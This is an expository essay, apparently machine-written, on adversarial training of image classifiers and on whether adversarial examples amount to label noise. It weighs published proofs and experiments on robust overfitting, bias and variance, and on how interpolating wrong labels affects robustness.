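# Adversarial examples as label noise and the effects on generalisation

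## What adversarial training does and what the label-noise claim says

An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list. Neural network classifiers do this well on ordinary pictures but fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures an attacker has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to make the network misclassify them. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures that keep their original labels. New alterations are generated to fool the network as it changes during training. Networks trained this way resist attack far better than those trained only on unaltered pictures. However, they tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures, and they often lose some of their resistance late in training.

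One explanation for these losses is label noise, which means errors in the training labels. If the alteration changes what a picture shows, even a little, the old label no longer quite fits, and the network is in effect learning from such errors. Whether adversarial training really suffers from label noise depends a good deal on how one interprets the claim.

### The attack and the training objective

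CIFAR-10 is a widely used dataset of small images in ten classes. A photograph of a cat from this dataset has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, x, together with the label y, "cat". An attacker may add a perturbation δ that changes each number by at most ε, the perturbation radius. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This limit on each number is called an ℓ∞ limit; an ℓ2 limit instead caps the overall length of δ. The attack succeeds if the network's most probable class for x + δ is not "cat".

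Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every permitted perturbation. Researchers cannot search every permitted perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still gets right. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower the figure. Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. They write that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work on the problem.

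Adversarial training builds the attacker into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, which for N training images reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network, θ its adjustable parameters, and ℓ the loss, which is large when the prediction is far from the label. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the version of the cat on which the network does worst. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts θ so that the network answers "cat" even for that version. The attacker changes x but y stays the same, and the whole dispute is about this inherited label.

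The attacker's problem has no exact solution for a network of any size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from the cat photograph plus a random shift within the permitted radius. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 input numbers, which shows for each number whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every number by a fixed step α in the harmful direction. Then it pulls any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit (the "projection"), and repeats:

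$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Seven steps could move a pixel value by 14, so the attack has to pull it back to within 8 of the original. To test whether the attack could stand in for the true maximum, they restarted it 100,000 times from different random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Training against a one-step attack failed when ε was large, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that one step can produce.

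Once PGD has produced an altered image of a cat, the trainer takes an ordinary learning step on that image, still labelled "cat". In early results, the same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained model reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

A widely used variant handles the label differently. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, has a loss with two terms:

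$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

TRADES applies the label "cat" only to the original photograph. For the altered photograph, x′, the training target is the network's current prediction on the original. The weight 1/λ sets how much agreement between the two predictions counts in training. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. TRADES therefore avoids assigning a fixed label to x′, but it still assumes that both photographs should get the same prediction.

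### Lower clean accuracy and robust overfitting

Besides the drop from 95.2% to 87.3%, adversarial training does a second harm, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* when they kept training. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, long after they have fitted their training set, but the adversarially trained network got worse. On CIFAR-10, its robust test error reached 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the learning step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives their error rates at the checkpoint with the lowest robust error and at the end of training.

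| Dataset | Limit on the change | Robust error, best → end | Clean error, same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% → 62.5% | 37.5% → 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

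The last column matters for the label-noise claim because, on CIFAR-10, the network became slightly better on ordinary images during the same epochs in which it lost eight points of robustness. Most of the loss in clean accuracy was already present at the best checkpoint, where clean error was 13.9%, against roughly 5% for a network with standard training. So whatever causes robust overfitting in that run is not what lowers clean accuracy, and an explanation of one may not explain the other. Clean error did rise along with robust error on CIFAR-100 under the ℓ2 limit, and on ImageNet, although the final ImageNet figure varies by about 14 points between epochs.

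Rice and colleagues tested the usual remedies for overfitting. Penalising large weights, masking parts of the training images and blending pairs of images did no better than stopping early. Early stopping needs only a small set of held-out images to decide when to stop. With 1,000 held out, a smaller CIFAR-10 network finished at 46.9% robust error, against 46.7% at its best checkpoint. Only extra images with machine-made labels, combined with early stopping, did clearly better, at 40.2%. TRADES also overfitted, with robust error rising from about 45% to 50.6%, so replacing the fixed label with the network's own prediction on the clean image does not by itself prevent overfitting.

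These results are from 2020, but more recent papers still report the phenomenon. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, show that it worsens as the radius grows, from mild at 2/255 to severe at 8/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. There is also no agreed cause. The explanations that More, Das and colleagues (2026) list in *Does Order Matter* range from particular subsets of adversarial examples to the stability of the training process.

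### Noisy labels, hard examples and memorisation

Label noise usually means incorrect labels in the data, such as a picture of a cat labelled "dog". *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and broken sensors among its causes, and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training data. In the simplest model of label noise, each correct label has a fixed probability of being replaced by one drawn at random. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a more general model, which uses a table of the probabilities that an item of true class i is labelled j, for every pair of classes. Such a table can show that cats are mislabelled as dogs more often than as trucks.

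In both models, each picture has one correct class, but some pictures don't. If 90% of the pictures that look just like a certain blurred one are cats and 10% are dogs, the true label distribution for that picture is 90% cat and 10% dog. A soft label can give both probabilities, while a hard label gives all the weight to one class. Hard labels can still reproduce the true distribution over many such pictures, if nine are labelled "cat" for every one labelled "dog". Training labels are noisy when their distribution differs from the true one, for instance when all of these pictures are labelled "cat".

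A lone cat marked "dog" among thousands of cats marked "cat" fits no general pattern, but a large network can still learn the wrong label by becoming sensitive to whatever is peculiar to that image. This is memorisation, in which the network gives a label only because that image was in its training set. Fitting all or nearly all of the training labels is called interpolation. Networks usually memorise images late in training, because learning a shared pattern reduces the loss on many images at once, while learning one image's peculiarities reduces it mainly on that image. A related tendency, spectral bias, is for networks to learn slowly varying functions first. An image whose loss stays high, or that the network learns late, is called a hard example. A correctly labelled cat in an odd pose may be as hard as a mislabelled one, so a list of high-loss images will contain both sorts.

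### Three readings of the claim

The claim that adversarial examples carry noisy labels can mean that the perturbation distorts the true label distribution, while training commonly keeps the original label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) make this argument in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. Their simplest illustration uses a set of identical inputs that are certain to belong to one class. If these are copies of our cat, and the attack leaves each copy 90% cat with the other 10% spread over the remaining nine classes, then labels drawn from the new distribution would be something other than "cat" one time in ten. Training labels every copy "cat", so a tenth of the labels are wrong, even though "cat" is still the best single answer for each image. Dong and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the true distribution varies, that some noise of this kind must arise, and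 they offer it as an explanation of robust overfitting.

A toy problem from Zhang and colleagues shows the extreme case. Inputs lie on a line cut into segments of length ε, and the correct class alternates from one segment to the next. A classifier that is right at every point has a clean error of zero and a robust error of 100%, since an attacker can always push a point into the neighbouring segment. The classifier then gives the correct answer for the new position, but this counts as an error because it differs from the old label. Whether photographs behave at all like this at a radius of 8/255 cannot be settled mathematically, because the altered images were not taken by a camera and so there is no natural frequency of cats and dogs among them. The evidence has to come from people looking at the images.

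The altered image can also still show a cat while the fine patterns that an ordinary network relies on now indicate "dog". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that such patterns carry real information. They picked a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks thoroughly mislabelled. Yet new networks trained on it scored 63.3% on the unaltered test set when the new classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. They scored 43.7% when each original class always went to the same wrong one, which made the visible content consistently misleading.

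When a cat image is altered to look like a dog to the network, adversarial training keeps the label "cat", whereas Ilyas and colleagues changed it to "dog". The network repeatedly sees dog-like patterns labelled "cat" and learns to disregard them. The labels are correct by human standards, and adversarial training is meant to have this effect. But the patterns do help the network recognise dogs in ordinary photographs, so disregarding them can reduce clean accuracy. This explains the first harm, the loss of clean accuracy, fairly directly, but it explains robust overfitting poorly, because robust overfitting begins only after a long period of successful training. The explanation also needs qualifying because Ilyas and colleagues attacked a standard network, whereas adversarial training attacks the current one, which may already have dropped many of these patterns.

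The weakest version of the claim is that fitting an adversarial example harms the network in the way that fitting a wrong label would, whether or not the example's own label is wrong. In experments with deliberately wrong labels on images, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that error under a PGD attack jumps sharply as the share of wrong labels grows, while ordinary test error rises much more slowly. Stopping training early limits both the memorising of wrong labels and the vulnerability to attack. This closely resembles what Rice and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, where robustness fell while clean accuracy held up, and early stopping prevented the drop.

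Wei and colleagues describe another possible cause of such symptoms, one that involves no wrong labels. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog, but because trucks also have wheels, they raise the probability it gives to "truck", which the hard label "car" penalises. Early in adversarial training the network uses such shared features. Later, when little loss remains, it drops them in favour of features specific to one class and becomes easier to fool on new images. Wei and colleagues measured the use of shared features during training and found it highest around the most robust checkpoint and lower at the end. Soft labels from a second trained network kept the shared features in use, and they cite a gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with targets of this kind. Dong and colleagues would attribute the same gain to the removal of label noise, so the gain is weak evidence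 that the hard labels were wrong.

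## Deriving label noise from the perturbation

The gain from soft labels does not show whether the hard labels were wrong. Dong and colleagues also try to prove mathematically that an attack must create label noise, whatever happens later in training. Some later work takes this conclusion as given. For example, *Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the noisy labels in adversarial training mainly to a mismatch between distributions, and introduces a method of refining labels in response.

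The proof must show that the attack changes the true label distribution, and that a label copied from the original example to the perturbed one is then sometimes wrong.

### The lemmas and the main theorem

Dong and colleagues treat the true label of an image, Y, as a random draw from the image's true label distribution. An annotator assigns a label Ỹ, which is an error if it differs from Y. Label noise is the share of training examples with an error. They assume the clean dataset has no label noise, so its assigned and true labels follow the same distribution. The trainer then copies each assigned label to the altered image x′, whose true label distribution may differ from the original image's.

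The paper measures the difference using total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probabilities change from 90% cat and 10% dog to 70% cat and 30% dog, the distance is 0.2.

Lemma 4.1 concerns an attacker who knows the true label distribution. Write f(x) for the true probability of the assigned label. The attacker takes one step of length ε in the direction in which f falls fastest. Dong and colleagues bound the resulting distance from below:

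$$\big\|P(Y|x)-P(Y'|x')\big\|_{TV} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big(1-f(x)\big)\frac{m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}M$$

Here L is the fastest rate at which f can change, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvatures of f within the permitted radius (the extreme eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian). The distance is at least half the drop in f. The drop is roughly ε times the slope of f at x, and the term with M allows for the curve flattening out along the way. To show that the slope is not close to zero, the proof compares x with a peak where f reaches 1 and the slope is zero. Since f changes no faster than L, x is at least (1 − f)/L from the peak. If the slope changes by at least m per unit of distance, the slope at x is at least m(1 − f)/L.

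Lemma 4.2 uses the distance to calculate a minimum share of wrong labels. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) give an informal proof in *Double Descent in Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the paper. If 100 copies of an altered image are assigned 90 "cat" labels and 10 "dog" labels, but the true labels are 70 "cat" and 30 "dog", then at most 70 copies can be correctly labelled "cat" and at most 10 "dog". At least 20 of the 100 labels are therefore wrong, which matches the distance of 0.2. A real training set is a finite sample, so the lemma subtracts an allowance for chance. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the allowance is only 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

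Theorem 4.3 combines the lemmas. With q for the data quality, meaning the average true probability of the assigned labels, N for the number of images and 1 − β for the confidence level, it gives

$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\frac{m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2N}}$$

Dong and colleagues conclude that label noise grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the data, and they point out that robust overfitting also worsens with both. The theorem supports this conclusion less firmly than it may appear to, because a rising lower bound does not prove that the label noise itself rises. The bound also starts to fall once the radius is large enough, because of its ε² term. Without the chance allowance, it peaks at ε = (1 − q)m/(LM) and returns to zero at twice that radius.

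Real attackers do not know the true label distribution, so Dong and colleagues extend the argument to a trained network. Lemma 4.4 states that an adversarially trained network approximates the true distribution with high probability, and Theorem 4.5 repeats the lower bound with the approximation error subtracted. That error is too large for the theorem to be useful. If L′ is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change, the leading term is at most L′ε/2, while the subtracted error is at least 2L′ε. The bound is therefore never positive, and the share of wrong labels cannot be negative in any case. Dong and colleagues also concede, when discussing the limits of their relabelling method, that the approximation may be poor without careful regularisation.

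### An example with two overlapping classes

A case with a known true distribution makes the size of the effect easier to judge. Let each input be a single number. Positive examples follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on +1, negative examples follow one centred on −1, both have variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) analyses the same arrangement in any number of dimensions. At position x the positive curve is e^(2x) times as high as the negative one, so the true probability of the positive class is the logistic function

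$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

An attacker with ε = 0.5 moves every positive example half a unit to the left.

| Position of a positive example | True probability of "positive" | After the attack | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.75% | 99.33% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 98.20% | 95.26% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 88.08% | 73.11% | 15.0 |
| 0.25 | 62.25% | 37.75% | 24.5 |

For the example at 3, the inherited label is almost as likely to be correct as before the attack. At 1 it is still the best guess, but noticeably less certain. At 0.25 the attack moves the input across the boundary, and "negative" becomes the better answer. The shift averages about 13 points over all examples, but it is very uneven. About 16% of positive examples lie beyond 2, and they contribute less than 2% of the total shift.

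The amount of noise to expect in photographs therefore depends on how many of them resemble the example at 0.25 and how many resemble the example at 3. In the earlier version, Dong and colleagues assume that nearly all clean images have a true class probability close to 1. This assumption weakens their theorem, because if q is close to 1, then 1 − q is close to zero, and so is the amount of noise the theorem can guarantee.

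### The curvature condition

Lemma 4.1 requires m to be positive, which means that f must be convex, or bend upwards, everywhere within the radius. In the example, f is a logistic curve, which bends upwards only where its value is below one half and flattens towards 1 above that. The lemma can therefore apply only to examples whose label is the less probable one, which excludes the examples at 3, 2 and 1.

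With more than one dimension, even those are excluded, because the probability varies only along the line joining the two class centres. It is flat in every other direction, so the smallest curvature is never above zero. The proof is also contradictory because it requires both upward curvature and a peak with zero slope. A function that curves upwards in all directions can have zero slope only at a minimum.

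Convexity would also limit the noise. If a convex curve falls by some amount on one side of a point, it must rise by at least as much at the same distance on the other side, and a probability cannot rise above 1. If f is 99.8% at x and convex throughout the radius, the attack can lower it by at most 0.2 percentage points.

For the two Gaussian classes, a simpler argument proves the conclusion. Where f is concave, the drop is at least ε times the slope, and the slope of this logistic curve is 2f(1 − f). As long as the input stays on its own side of the boundary, f is at least one half, so the drop is at least ε(1 − f). At x = 1 this guarantees a drop of at least 6 points, and the actual drop is 15. The noise therefore does grow with the radius and with ambiguity in this case, and the bound has no ε² term. Dong and colleagues nearly made this argument in the earlier version, where they assumed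 that the slope is proportional to 1 − f for nearly certain inputs and checked the assumption on a mixture of Gaussians. The published proof fails for this simplest case, even though its conclusion is true there. For photographs, nobody knows the shape of f, so the conclusion remains a conjecture.

### Attacking the true classifier

The attacker in Lemma 4.1 changes an image of a cat in the direction that most quickly lowers the true probability of the label "cat". A real attacker follows the gradient of a network, which may point in a different direction. For a small step of size ε, the true probability falls by about ε times its slope in the steepest direction times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 1 if the two directions match. For a random direction among 3,072 pixel values, it is typically about 1/55, and the true label distribution hardly changes.

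Dong and colleagues make this argument about Gaussian noise, reasoning that random noise is almost always at right angles to the differences between real images, so it leaves the true distribution unchanged and creates no label noise. An attack on a network could fall anywhere between random noise and the ideal attack of the lemma. They place it nearer the ideal for two reasons. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs, and to people they often show characteristics of another class. Transfer between networks is weak support, since networks trained on the same pictures can share patterns that people ignore, as the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated. What people see in the altered images is much better evidence, though it has to be collected at the radius used in training.

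Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, start from the same worry but define adversarial perturbations differently. They judge a perturbation against a reference classifier, which for pictures is human vision. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the reference gives the same class before and after and the attacked model's prediction changes. If the attacked model is the reference, no perturbation can qualify. The attack in Lemma 4.1 is of this kind, so by their definition it produces no adversarial examples, only inputs whose true label distribution has changed. The proof thus assumes that attacks on networks change what the picture shows, which is the point most in dispute.

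Suggala and colleagues also work out when such changes matter. A classifier is Bayes optimal if it picks the most probable class for every input. They prove that, under their definition and with any function allowed as a classifier, minimising ordinary and adversarial errors together gives a Bayes optimal classifier, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. Under the usual definition, with inherited labels, the result still holds if the most probable class never changes within ε of any input. This condition allows a perturbation that takes a picture from 100% cat to 90% cat. Dong and colleagues would count a tenth of the perturbed picture's labels as noise, but a Bayes optimal classifier would still choose cat. However, the theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not show whether label noise harms a network trained on 50,000 images.

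### Whether a 10% shift equals 10% wrong labels

The 90% cat comes from an example of identical copies that Dong and colleagues use to illustrate their claim. They infer that even this slight distortion is equivalent to at least 10% noisy labels, and warn that label noise in adversarial training may be stronger than people suppose because the attack distorts every input. The example assumes the 10% shift. Theorem 4.3 could not establish it, because 1 − q is zero for inputs that are certain to be cats, so the theorem does not guarantee any noise.

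Given the shift, about ten labels in 100 copies are wrong, but they affect a network differently from ten ordinary wrong labels. Ordinary noise makes the labels more mixed than the true classes. If an annotator marks ten of 100 cat images as dogs, trucks and so on, no single prediction fits all the labels. The lowest average cross-entropy loss that one prediction can reach is 0.54, and a network can go lower only by memorising individual images. Inherited labels are less mixed than the true classes, because all 100 copies are labelled "cat". A network can therefore bring the loss to zero by confidently predicting "cat" for every copy, without memorising any of them.

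Suppose the trainer now changes a tenth of the inherited labels at random. The assigned labels are then 90% "cat", matching the true distribution, so the total variation distance falls from 0.1 to zero. But the share of wrong labels, as Dong and colleagues define it, rises from 10% to 19%, because the random changes seldom land on the copies whose true label is different. So the total variation distance can fall while the rate of label errors rises, even though Lemma 4.2 links the two by an inequality.

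*NoiLin* describes a method that adds random wrong labels to adversarial training, choosing new ones at each epoch and increasing their share once robust overfitting begins. The method substantially reduces this overfitting. That result makes more sense if inherited labels are too certain, because labels that change at random from epoch to epoch average out to a soft label. If inherited labels acted like random errors, adding more random errors ought to make the overfitting worse.

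*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* also reports evidence against the equivalence. It shuffles the labels of training images that the network cannot learn robustly, and robust test accuracy falls in the same way as it does with the correct labels. So the damage from those images, at least, does not depend on whether their labels are right.

### Noise that adds variance, or a systematic bias

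Dong and colleagues use variance to explain how label noise leads to robust overfitting. If the same network is trained on many different training sets, variance is how much its predictions differ from one set to the next, and bias is how far the average prediction is from the right answer. Random labelling errors raise variance because each training set contains different errors and the network fits them.

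An altered cat image with an inherited label is labelled "cat" in every training set where it appears. If the true probability of "cat" is 90%, that target is too high by 0.1 every time, which gives a squared bias of 0.01 and no variance. Labels drawn at random from the true distribution would be right on average, with a variance of 0.09. Replacing the inherited labels with these would remove the squared bias but add nine times as much variance. A soft label of 90% has neither bias nor variance.

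The two Gaussian classes show how such a bias affects a model. The attack moves positive examples from around +1 to around +0.5 and negative ones from around −1 to around −0.5. Among the attacked inputs, the probability of "positive" at position x is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a gentler curve than before. A logistic model trained on unlimited attacked data learns that curve. It gives an unaltered input at 1 a 73% probability of being positive, but the true probability is 88%. Each label is too certain, yet the model becomes too cautious because the attack makes the two classes overlap more. The boundary stays at zero, so the mismatch biases the probabilities without affecting accuracy, and clean error remains at 15.9%. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves that the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes is always linear, and in this example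 it is also the best ordinary classifier.

Because the attack mixes the classes, Dong and colleagues can still argue that it increases variance. Before the attack, 15.9% of labels disagree with the best guess for their position; afterwards 30.9% do. The positions of these labels vary from sample to sample, so a model trained on limited data places the boundary less precisely. Although each inherited label is fixed, together they behave more like noise than the clean labels did. This argument only holds where the attack makes the classes overlap. If every cat is more than 2ε from every dog, a network can fit all the attacked images without contradiction.

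Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, measured bias and variance directly. They split the training set in half, trained a network on each half, and compared their predictions on clean test images. They repeated this on CIFAR-10 for perturbation radii from zero to 20/255. Bias rose steadily with the radius and made up most of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the network could no longer fit its attacked training images. The pattern held on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

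If random label noise kept growing with the radius, variance should keep rising too, at least while the network could still fit the labels. Yu and colleagues did see variance rise throughout when they added Gaussian noise to the images once and kept it fixed. When they drew new noise at every step, variance rose and then fell, as it does in adversarial training. This difference is a reason for caution about the experiments Dong and colleagues use to support their theorem, which replace adversarial training with training on a fixed set of altered images.

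Yu and colleagues repeated the measurements on two Gaussian classes, this time with 100 dimensions and 100 training examples, and again found that the variance rose and then fell while the bias dominated. Here the bias dipped slightly before it grew, which they attribute to the linear classifier already being the best possible one. They suggest that the bias arises because adversarial training acts as a strong implicit regulariser, restricting the network to simpler functions even when it fits the training set perfectly, and they do not use wrong labels to explain it.

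Most of these figures measure clean error, so they are stronger evidence against label noise as a source of variance in clean accuracy than against label noise as a cause of robust overfitting. Early stopping, which limits robust overfitting, reduced variance in their measurements and slightly increased bias, so Dong and colleagues may be right about variance late in training. But a label that is always a little too certain introduces bias, and their theorems do not show how that bias would become variance.

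## What theory says about robust error when labels are wrong and when they are right

Dong and colleagues argue that attacks make some inherited labels wrong, but a further argument is needed to connect those labels with robust error on new images. Most proofs of such a connection use ordinary labelling errors instead of inherited labels. Other proofs assume every label is correct and examine whether robust error can still be high.

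### How one wrong label endangers its neighbours

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", and a network fits every training label, including that one. An attacker can then make the network misclassify any new cat photograph within ε of the mislabelled one by changing the new photograph into it. Clean accuracy hardly falls, because a new photograph is almost never identical to a training photograph and the network may be right everywhere else.

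*How benign is benign overfitting?* turns this into a theorem. When the data form single-class clusters so small that any two members lie within ε of each other, a classifier that fits a mislabelled training image can be attacked from anywhere in that image's cluster. If every cluster contains such an image, any classifier that fits them all has a robust error of 100%, even if its clean error is zero. With 100 equally common clusters and 1% of labels flipped at random, by the theorem's formula, about 76,000 training images are enough to make it 95% certain that every cluster contains a mislabelled one.

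The paper tests the idea on two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each of 4,000 training examples is a copy of the same "0" or the same "1" with random noise added to the pixels, and the researchers flip some of the labels. When the pixel noise is slight, the copies are almost identical and the network cannot learn the wrong labels, so its training error stays high, but its test error is low with or without an attack. When the pixel noise is strong, the network can tell the copies apart and fits every label. Over a range of flip rates, its test error then stays near zero without an attack but jumps under attack. Most of the successful adversarial examples lie close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation.

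Mislabelled images also turn up in the real MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. The researchers picked out several by eye and found that standard training fits their labels, whereas adversarial training and TRADES do not. They then gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network reached 100% training accuracy, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The paper presents this as evidence that adversarial training avoids memorising some label noise. However, the adversarially trained network must still have learned roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels, since about 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images received random labels and about 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong.

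The argument applies only partly to inherited labels, because it requires a label that differs from the most probable class. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, a model that still answers "positive" for an example pushed across the boundary gives a wrong answer among the negative inputs. Fitting an example that stays on its own side creates no wrong answer that another input could be perturbed to reach. Lowering the probability of "cat" from 100% to 90% therefore does no harm through this mechanism.

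### How many images the argument needs

Real photographs may not form tight clusters of a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove that assumption. They take any bounded region of the input space that contains a share p of the data, and count the balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it, K. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, and the number of training images N satisfies

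$$N \;\ge\; \frac{8K}{p\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2K}{\beta}$$

then with probability 1 − β every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least p/4. The result holds for any distribution of inputs and any kind of classifier.

The law is limited by the size of K, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and a radius of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the law requires at least 10^784 images. A tighter count of the balls gives about 10^548, which is also unattainable. Yet experiments with only 50,000 images already show harm from wrong labels.

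A better proof of the same general kind could not close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal construct a case in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Even with 1.01^d training points, some classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones, and still has a robust error close to zero when d is large. For the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is about 19 trillion points. In so many dimensions, the points lie so far apart that almost no test input can be perturbed into the tiny neighbourhoods of mislabelled points where the classifier is wrong.

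Real networks evidently do not confine their mistakes so neatly. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the difference with data that lie along a line in a plane. One type of classifier fits a mislabelled point with a tiny interval on the line. Another fits it with a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line at that point and whose wide head lies just above the line. Both types are right almost everywhere on the line, but the second gets many of the same points wrong when they are moved slightly upward. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that neural networks behave more like the second type, and they conjecture that a network with one hidden layer needs only a moderate number of samples before wrong labels make it vulnerable.

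Which labels are wrong also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 with human labels, about 9% of which are wrong even after a majority vote among three annotators. A network that fitted these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness much more. The images that people mislabel tend to be unusual ones with few others nearby, so a wrong label there makes few test images vulnerable. The errors in inherited labels are not random either. In the Gaussian example they cluster near the class boundary, where inputs are vulnerable to attack even if every label is right. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate how much inherited labels reduce robustness.

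### Why more data can hurt

In regression, where the answer is a number, the cost of fitting noise can be calculated more exactly. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume that each training answer is the value of a smooth function plus a random error ξ. They measure the worst squared error that an attacker can cause by moving a test input by up to ε. Their question is how small any method can keep this risk if it must fit every training answer to within a tolerance t. Up to constant factors, the answer is

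$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,s)} \;+\; N^{-2s/(2s+d)} \;+\; \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|x_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-t\big)_+^2\,dx$$

where s describes how smooth the function is and d is the number of inputs. The ε term arises because the true function itself changes within the radius, and the N term because the data are limited. Every method pays these two costs. The integral is the extra cost of close fitting. For each test input x, it takes the training points that the attacker can reach and finds the one with the largest error beyond the tolerance (the plus sign means that anything below zero counts as zero). The fitted function has to pass close to that bad answer, so the attacker moves there.

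The largest of many random errors is, on average, larger than the largest of a few. If a method fits the training labels exactly and the label errors are Gaussian with variance 1, the expected square of the largest error is 1 with one training point within the attacker's reach, about 3.8 with ten and about 7.7 with a hundred. More data puts more points within reach. These extra points improve the estimate when a method averages out the noise, but when it fits the noise, each one adds another chance of a large error. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

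Their simulations with a single input show both effects. At a radius of 0.1, as the sample grew from 80 to 300, the adversarial error of a method that fits every point rose from 1.233 to 2.246, while that of a smoother method, which fits no point exactly, fell from 0.191 to 0.121. They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. A tolerance that grows slowly with the sample size N, in proportion to the square root of log N, is enough to remove the extra error under attack.

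Rice and colleagues found that additional images improved robustness on CIFAR-10. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because they combined the images with early stopping, which keeps the network from fitting its training set exactly.

The number of dimensions is a more serious difficulty. Peng and Yang assume that the data fill the input space fairly evenly. If 50,000 images filled the space of CIFAR-10 that way, the expected number within 8/255 of any test image would be practically zero, and so would the extra error. Peng and Yang acknowledge that a high dimension protects methods that fit the training data exactly, but they still conclude that networks which do so are fundamentally unable to be robust. For inputs as large as photographs, their bound supports this conclusion only if real images occupy a far smaller space than the pixel count suggests.

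### Robust overfitting with no noise at all

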